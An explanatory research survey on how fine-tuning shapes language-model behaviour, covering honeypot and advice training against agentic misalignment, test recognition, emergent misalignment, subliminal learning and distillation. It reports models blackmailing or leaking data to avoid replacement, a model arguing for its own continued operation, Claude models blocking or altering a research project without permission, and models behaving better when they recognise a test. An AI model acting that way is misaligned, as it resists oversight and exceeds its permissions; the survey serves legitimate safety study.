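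To get responses with more ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, such as to think carefully and act transparently. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without them. In one of the resulting transcripts, the assistant notes that changing performance data would be falsification and decides to object openly to the unfair metric instead. In all these experiments, the reasoning appeared in the visible response because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's private thinking. They got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so dataset size can't explain the improvement.

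In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only has to help. For example, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to recommend a specific limit, explains why the operations team and others should help decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing human control.

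These conversations differ greatly from the tests, where the model acts on its own and its survival is at stake. Yet training on 3 million tokens of advice reduced misaligned actions as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. A model that had only memorised what to do in a honeypot wouldn't generalise this way.

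Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on users' dilemmas instead. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn why good behaviour makes sense, because demonstrations alone are often not enough. The results fit this conclusion, but they don't isolate the effect of reasons. In the final rewriting step, Claude revised each response using the relevant part of its constitution, which may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. The added instructions in the honeypot experiment could also have changed what the assistant did after it turned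 down the unethical option.

de la Fuente and Conmy tried to separate the two by keeping the recommendation the same and changing the reasons. They wrote three versions of 2,500 answers to everyday questions that involve animals. All three versions of one answer recommend moving a harmless spider outside. Two of them mention that the spider may be able to suffer or have experiences that matter, while the third recommends the same thing because it avoids a mess.

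On 200 new prompts, models trained on the two versions with moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than a model trained on the third version. They didn't bring up animals when asked about programming. However, a judge model scored how much concern each response showed, and the third version contained very little such concern, so the test partly measured whether the models wrote text like their training data. Checking whether the models' recommendations changed would be more informative, for instance when a user asks about pest control and only mentions price.

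In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue for its own continued operation. The version with the most explicit first-person reasons produced the strongest effect in 36 simulated conversations. In one, the model was a university's help-desk assistant and still recommended keeping itself available, even though the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note without a sales pitch. The comparison data again contained related arguments, such as the cost of losing stored context, so this experiment also isn't a clean test of training with reasons against training without them. But it suggests that including reasons can strengthen unwanted behaviour as well as good behaviour.

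### Training on the reasons first

Li and colleagues also used the method from the cheese experiment to reduce agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that follow it.

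In the tests, by contrast, the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the emails that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent that. The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions. The baseline in the second row used conversations with written-out reasoning about the spec, but no documents.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
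| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

When training included the documents, even fine-tuning on conversations without written-out reasoning did better than the baseline. Li and colleagues point out that this could help with monitoring, because a developer who doesn't train a model's reasoning directly has more grounds for treating it as a sign of what the model is doing.

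They then varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B, training on the documents first gave similar results with about a fortieth of the conversations. For Qwen3-32B, using conversations that included reasoning, it took about a tenth as many. These fractions don't count the documents themselves. With the largest sets of conversations, Qwen3-32B's rate fell close to zero with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples needed, at least for a model that already reasons well. But when both versions score near zero, the test can't show whether one would do better in harder situations.

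de la Fuente and Conmy tested the released versions of Qwen3-32B again and found a similar overall benefit. The version with documents misbehaved in 4.3% of runs and the one without in 12.3%. All of the improvement came from one scenario, in which the rate of leaking data fell from 20% to zero. In a scenario where the model could let somebody die, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. They also found that an earlier judge model had flagged about twice as many of these cases as the one they ended up using, so small differences between such rates don't mean much. Fine-tuning on the conversations, which Claude wrote, also made Qwen3-32B worse at answering science questions.

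Li and colleagues used the same method to test whether a spec should explain its rules. They compared three specs with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the values behind each one, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misaligned actions.

The explanations did work better against one kind of mistake, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the plain rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. So reasons seem to help a model interpret a rule, but some of their benefit probably comes from making the rule more specific, which extra rules can do too.

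Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on general chats. The model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. The documents and stories contained no examples of the behaviour being tested, and many of the stories just described difficult conversations with users. The researchers included the stories because a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions.

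Versions of the model that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, though training on more text may explain both. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, so some of what they learned was apparently knowledge about a character called Claude rather than views they had adopted.

Documents about well-behaved AIs don't always have this effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) found that adding such documents to pretraining improved a model's behaviour, and that adding them only in the final 10% of base-model training kept most of the benefit. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same idea on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that choose the right action, another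 on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

The copies differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. On most chat tests, however, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. The three had similar average scores on tests where the model acted as an agent. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made AI safety more prominent to the model without teaching it which side to take.

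Several differences could explain why Anthropic's documents worked better. Li and colleagues trained the model on their documents and then on conversations that applied the same spec, and neither stage worked nearly as well alone. Kutasov and colleagues described one character in detail and told the model that this character was Claude, while OpenAI's documents covered many fictional AIs. The models, later training and tests also differed, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

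### Values or recognition of a test

The OpenAI researchers also mention that, in all of these experiments, training on documents about AI safety could make a model better at recognising safety tests without making it behave better elsewhere. Honeypots raise the same problem, since good behaviour in them fits both the rule "don't blackmail people" and the rule "don't blackmail people when it looks like a test". A model following either rule would score well on any test it recognises.

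In its original study, Anthropic found that the model misbehaved less when it wrote that it was in a test than when it wrote that the situation was real. This comparison can't establish that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because some scenarios may have seemed both less realistic and less tempting to the model.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for the model trained on honeypots, describes a more direct experiment. Researchers found features in the model's internal activations that respond to fake or suspicious situations. Some had become more active on honeypots over training. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often. In one scenario, it normally refused to train a system on private data marked "do not use", but with one feature suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

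So Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. But even with the features suppressed, it did at least about as well as earlier Claude models, which suggests that other improvements were real. Anthropic also points out that noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, so the effect doesn't have to involve deception.

Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores are hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic says in Haiku 4.5's system card, in a passage the programmer Willison quotes on his blog, that it left out the full results of these tests for this reason. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative of real situations.

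Opus 4.5 provides better evidence that the advice data taught something more general. Anthropic's system card for the model describes a similar experiment, in which suppressing test recognition made no difference in the tests of research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime, and increased blackmail only slightly. In a broader set of simulated conversations, misbehaviour rose modestly. Suppressing random features also raised it, but by less, so some of the increase probably came simply from disturbing the model's activations.

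The forum post *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* offers the tentative explanation that training on users' dilemmas made the model depend less on noticing a test as a reminder to do the right thing. This is plausible, but Anthropic used different features and tests for the two models, so the results aren't directly comparable. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on honeypots and another on advice, then suppress test recognition the same way in both.

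After training on advice, Opus 4.5 still suspected that it was being tested, and by the end of training it mentioned this suspicion about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic thinks the training may have contributed to this, because a model that learns to consider the motives behind a prompt will sometimes conclude that the motive is to test it. Teaching a model to reason about ethics could therefore make it recognise tests more often but also make its good behaviour less dependent on recognising them.

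The experiments on Sonnet 4 avoid part of the problem. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they weren't in its pretraining data, and the advice data contain no honeypots that could teach it to spot one. It could still have recognised the scenarios as contrived. Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activations largely distinguish the two, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

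New scenarios can also reveal problems that the old ones miss. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a research project that the model objected to on ethical grounds. Each of five recent Claude models blocked or changed the work without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs, though the models told the team that they had done so.

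## Broad effects of narrow training and how long they last

Training on a few thousand narrow examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. A model can also pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them. These changes often don't last, because later training on harmless data can undo both good and bad behaviour. But sometimes bad behaviour that seemed to be gone returns when a prompt resembles the original training data.

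### Insecure code and malicious answers

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the example didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In one case described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a user told the model they had had enough of their husband, and it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

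After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of eight questions 20% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers picked those eight afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. GPT-4o almost never gave such answers before fine-tuning. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less, and the smaller GPT-4o mini was affected only when asked for code.

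The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control experiments that help explain the effect. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. This suggests that the flawed code matters mainly because of what it implies about an assistant that would write it without a warning. The misaligned model also refused harmful requests more often than a jailbroken model, which is fine-tuned to accept them, so the training had not just removed its refusals.

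The educational control produced some misalignment in a later test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), and the model again did well on the standard questions. But when they framed the questions as material for a class, as in the training data, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

Fine-tuning on bad advice can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set caused more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct advice caused none. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

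The examples may not have to be harmful. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological preferences. These rates are close to the rate for insecure code on the wider set of questions.

Some of the answers are also more odd than evil. In the forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a copy of the insecure-code model wrote that it would make kindness mandatory if it ruled the world. A single misalignment rate can't show these differences, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users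 harmful advice.

### How much bad data it takes

Betley and colleagues saw little misalignment after training on 500 different examples and a lot after training on 6,000. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 and varied the share of bad examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were bad.

The threshold also depends on the test. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats and found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they told the model to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

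In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Diluting bad data can therefore limit misaligned behaviour to certain contexts without removing it, and a developer who tests only general questions won't notice it.

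Some models are also more susceptible than others. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. Across models, the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). But training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, so misalignment doesn't always require a large model. That advice is much closer than insecure code to the test questions about harm and safety, though, so less of the change counts as a broad effect.

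The models that insecure code did affect had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before their alignment measurably declined, so stopping early avoided most of the problem. With medical advice, stopping early enough always meant losing more than a tenth of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment a result of overtraining, but their full run was a single pass over 5,400 examples, which is not excessive by ordinary standards.

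### Selecting a character from pretraining

Wang and colleagues attribute the broad effect to characters, or personas, that the model learned in pretraining. A base model has to predict the words of honest advisers, cynics and villains, so it learns which traits tend to occur together. When every training response is bad advice, making a malicious character more active lowers the loss on all of them, and the model also starts to show that character's other traits. Researchers at Anthropic have generalised this idea as the persona selection model.

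This account is consistent with the earlier point that training examples can't distinguish between two rules that predict them equally well. "Write insecure code when asked for Python" and "act like someone who wants to harm the user" both fit the examples, so which one the model learns depends on which was easier to learn from the start. In the educational control, "act like an honest teacher's assistant" fits the examples just as well.

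Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. They named one of the strongest the toxic persona feature because it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature also separated all the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones.

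Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Activating a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the claim that the characters come from pretraining. However, the feature labels are partly interpretation, and several of the ten strongest features in GPT-4o concern sarcasm rather than malice.

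Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with RL, which supplies only a score for each answer. These scores probably contain too little information to describe a malicious character in detail, but they could be enough to select one that the model already represents. Some of the models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the account. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the prompts that had been closer tended to get more harmful answers. This held in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues,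 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned the answers to particular prompts would be.

If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil character, it should have a similar effect to prompting the model to be evil. Li, Dai and colleagues prompted four models this way and found almost no correlation, on average, between harmfulness and distance from the training data. They also found that rewriting advice examples as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half, although the content stayed the same.

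Different datasets seem to activate different characters. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%.

These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning produces a single evil character that appears in every context. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it makes certain characters more likely in contexts like the training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results. The average for evil prompts also obscures large differences between models. In Olmo 3.1, distance mattered as much for the evil prompt as for fine-tuning, while in Gemma 3 the relationship was reversed. But the context-dependent explanation could fit almost any result, because a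 researcher can always suppose that a different character appears in each context. Testing it requires some independent sign of which character is active, such as the persona features.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from examples that show no visible sign of it, whereas the examples that cause emergent misalignment at least contain something bad. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model is told in its prompt that it loves owls, and it writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The same happens when the teacher produces code or written-out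 reasoning instead of numbers.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls that any model could read, since a different student should then learn it too.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and training or some other change moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights alter the outputs on the student's training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top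 J \Delta_T$. The overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights therefore move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did, whatever the prompts are about, unless the teacher's change does not affect these outputs. A student with different initial weights would mostly learn to correct for that difference, so its weights need not move in the teacher's direction at all.

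The theorem covers only one small step. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains, it doesn't guarantee that later steps will continue in the same direction, especially once the teacher is far from the starting point. It also doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will become strong enough to notice.

A small experiment with networks that recognise handwritten digits follows training beyond the first step. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the setup, in which each network has extra "ghost" outputs that don't stand for any digit. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. The student still gains some ability to recognise digits, though it has never seen one. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the overlap between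 learning to copy these outputs and learning the digits was weak but stayed positive throughout training.

In language models, Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts behaviour when added to a model's activations. A prompt about loving cats moves the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. The same direction affects number sequences differently in different models, which would explain why the trait doesn't pass from one model to a different one.

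Their account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Of 16 animal preferences tested in Qwen2.5-7B, the student usually learned the ones they could induce with a steering vector. It learned none of the four for which the vector had no effect. In these open models, subliminal learning appeared only with low-rank training such as LoRA, not with full fine-tuning, so the risk to a developer may depend on the training method as well as the source of the data.

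Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can spread between models in the same way as a harmless trait, such as a preference for owls. Checking the content of the training examples would not reveal the misalignment.

### Similar activations, different features

These behavioural changes can be broad without changing much inside the model. When Chopra compared Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning, using new examples of each training task, the first measure was cosine similarity,

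$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the activations for the same token before and after training. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The second measure applied the same formula to the features that a sparse autoencoder found in those activations. The model has 26 layers, and the table compares an early one with a late one.

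| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations changed more than it may seem from their similarity of 0.96. That similarity corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28% of the new activation's length. The feature similarity, however, can exaggerate a change, because the autoencoder sets a feature's score to zero if it is below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the score falls from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature disappears.

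Neither measure shows how much the model's behaviour changed, and the steering experiments show that a small movement in the right direction can change behaviour a lot. Chopra also started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, so the results show what up to 2,000 more examples do to an existing assistant, not how much a base model changes when it becomes one. The results also can't show whether the changes extended to unrelated prompts, because all the test examples came from the training task.

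### How later training undoes a behaviour

Further training on different data also helps show how deep a change goes. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Fewer than 200 examples reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery. About 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned a Qwen model trained on risky advice, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and a second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, so the original result may have depended partly on a change in style.

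Recovery can also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary helpful chats, and its answers to the standard questions became almost entirely harmless. When they asked for answers in the format of the coding data, 0.41% were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format.

Good behaviour wears off in the same way. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-32B against agentic misalignment, one on conversations alone and the other on documents and then conversations. De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both on unrelated, generic requests paired with Qwen's own answers.

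They measured how much of the original improvement each version lost,

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{m_{\text{later}} - m_{\text{trained}}}{m_{\text{base}} - m_{\text{trained}}}$$

where each $m$ is a rate of misaligned actions, and "base" is Qwen3-32B before either kind of training. At its worst point, the version trained only on conversations had lost 88% of the improvement. The version that had trained on documents first had lost 39%. If training had reduced the rate from 45% to 10%, for example, these losses would bring it back up to about 41% and 24%. Both figures come from a single run, so the difference is clearer than its exact size.

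Meanwhile, the models' accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, recovered after falling in the first round of training. A developer who checked only capability after the later training would see an improvement and miss the loss of good behaviour.

Mixing the generic examples into the original training worked much better than adding them afterwards. The table shows results for models that de la Fuente and Conmy trained themselves on about 10,000 examples of the intended values and about 3,000 generic requests answered by Qwen.

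| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA accuracy | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Examples of the intended values only | 48.0% | about 2% |
| Generic examples mixed in from the start | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Generic examples added afterwards | 71.2% | 41.0% |

The last row comes from an earlier series of runs, so small differences don't mean much, but the difference in misaligned actions is very large. Mixing the data probably helps because each update has to suit both kinds of example. When the generic examples come last, nothing in the loss rewards keeping the earlier behaviour. The behaviour survived about equally well whether it was trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA.

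Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical explanation of why strongly trained behaviour can be easy to reverse. It concerns the part of an SFT step that lowers the scores of tokens the model already favours. In a simplified case with one token and no overlap between the tokens that lead to aligned and misaligned responses, this part pushes the aligned share $s$ in proportion to

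$$s(1-s)\left[-s\,C^{+} + (1-s)\,C^{-}\right]$$

Here $C^{+}$ measures how concentrated the model's aligned responses are on a few tokens, and $C^{-}$ does the same for misaligned ones. Each is a sum of squared probabilities. If every refusal starts with the same word, $C^{+}$ is 1, and if there are ten equally likely first words, it is 0.1. When most responses are aligned, the expression is usually negative, and it is more negative when the aligned responses are all alike. Training on varied examples should therefore make a behaviour harder to reverse, and the experiments by Huang and colleagues are consistent with this. The effect occurs only during training, and continuing with examples that match the model's current responses would cancel it.

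Researchers have found that safety training mainly affects the first tokens of a response, which later fine-tuning can easily change.

Training may still affect a model after the behaviour it taught has faded. Huang and colleagues found that when they repeated the original alignment training, models relearned the behaviour faster than they had first learned it. This happened with safety training, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of responses.

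## Imitating a stronger model

Developers often fine-tune a model (the student) on responses written by a stronger model (the teacher), which is much cheaper than paying people to write them. The student quickly picks up the teacher's style. Examples of a particular kind of task can also teach it much of the teacher's skill at that task, but a general collection of chats adds little to what it knows or can do. In 2023, imitation therefore looked like a poor way to catch up with the best models. It works much better now, at least for mathematics and coding, mainly because the students are stronger and the examples contain full reasoning.

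### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

After ChatGPT came out, several groups fine-tuned open models on its responses, and some reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, estimated that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online.

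The imitation models at first looked competitive with ChatGPT. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. As with LIMA, this figure counts ties in the weaker model's favour. The test also left out coding prompts, because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

Gudibande and colleagues then measured accuracy on MMLU, on a set of programming problems, and on Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Training on general ChatGPT conversations didn't improve accuracy on any of them and sometimes lowered it. Accuracy improved with a larger base model but not with more conversations.

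The models had learned ChatGPT's style, though. The table shows how often their responses matched a ChatGPT response to the same prompt. The last column compares two ChatGPT responses, so it gives a rough upper limit.

| Feature of the response | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
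| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have had trouble telling them apart.

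Gudibande and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA had, and that a dataset about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining text couldn't make up the difference. They also warned that imitating a better-informed model might train the student to guess, which is Schulman's argument about hallucination.

### Broad and local imitation

These experiments tested broad imitation, which tries to reproduce everything the teacher can do. Local imitation tries to reproduce what it can do on a single task. To test this, Gudibande and colleagues repeatedly prompted ChatGPT to write question-and-answer pairs similar to ten from the Natural Questions validation set, until they had 6,000. The table gives scores on Natural Questions after training on these pairs or on the general conversations.

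| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions and answers | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

The narrow set closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. The general set, which had more than ten times as many examples, made both models worse.

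The models probably didn't learn many of the test's facts from the 6,000 pairs, but learned how to answer such questions using facts from their earlier training. The scoring may also explain part of the difference. Natural Questions normally gives credit only for an exact match, so if the answer is "Frank Sinatra", a friendly sentence containing the name would be marked wrong. The narrow examples had answers of a few words, while the general conversations taught a chattier style. The table is therefore good evidence that local imitation improves a score, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT's knowledge passed to the student or that broad imitation made the student forget facts.

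### Students of reasoning models

Training a student on a teacher's outputs is also called distillation. In traditional distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible token, but many developers now use the term for ordinary SFT on the teacher's text.

The best-known example since 2023 is a set of student models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 800,000 examples (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the students reasoned better than the original instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, close to the 77.9% of the much larger R1-Zero.

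Other groups soon repeated this with their own data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys these datasets, which typically contain mathematics or coding problems with checked reasoning from R1. LIMO, s1 and OpenThoughts are similar results.

DeepSeek also reports that its students did better than small models it trained directly with RL. This could be because a small model seldom finds a good solution for RL to reinforce. But the comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. A developer can only train students this way after somebody has done the expensive RL on a larger model.

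Several things had changed since the ChatGPT experiments. Qwen2.5 was a much better starting point than LLaMA, especially in mathematics. The examples also included the teacher's working, whereas a typical ChatGPT response from 2023 contained mostly conclusions. Early experiments on GSM8K had already shown how much the working helps. There was also far more data. If R1's responses averaged only 2,000 tokens, 800,000 of them would total 1.6 billion tokens, more than ten times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used.

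All this is closer to local than to broad imitation, because mathematics and coding are a small part of what R1 can do. A high AIME score doesn't show that a student has learned its teacher's knowledge of history, for example.

### Copying commercial models at scale

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues called imitation a moderate concern for AI companies. Some of those companies now treat it as a serious threat. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a normal way for leading developers to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objects that competitors can use it to acquire another company's capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost.

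Anthropic later made larger accusations against people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. In June 2026 it told two US senators that these people had generated over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The same report says OpenAI is strongly concerned about coordinated copying of its systems, and that the two companies are working with Google to detect it. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later figure of over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

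The company making these accusations has a commercial interest, although US agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese firms. The figures also measure how much text the accused companies collected, not how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* similarly notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Still, 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its R1 students, so even a small usable share would make a large training set.

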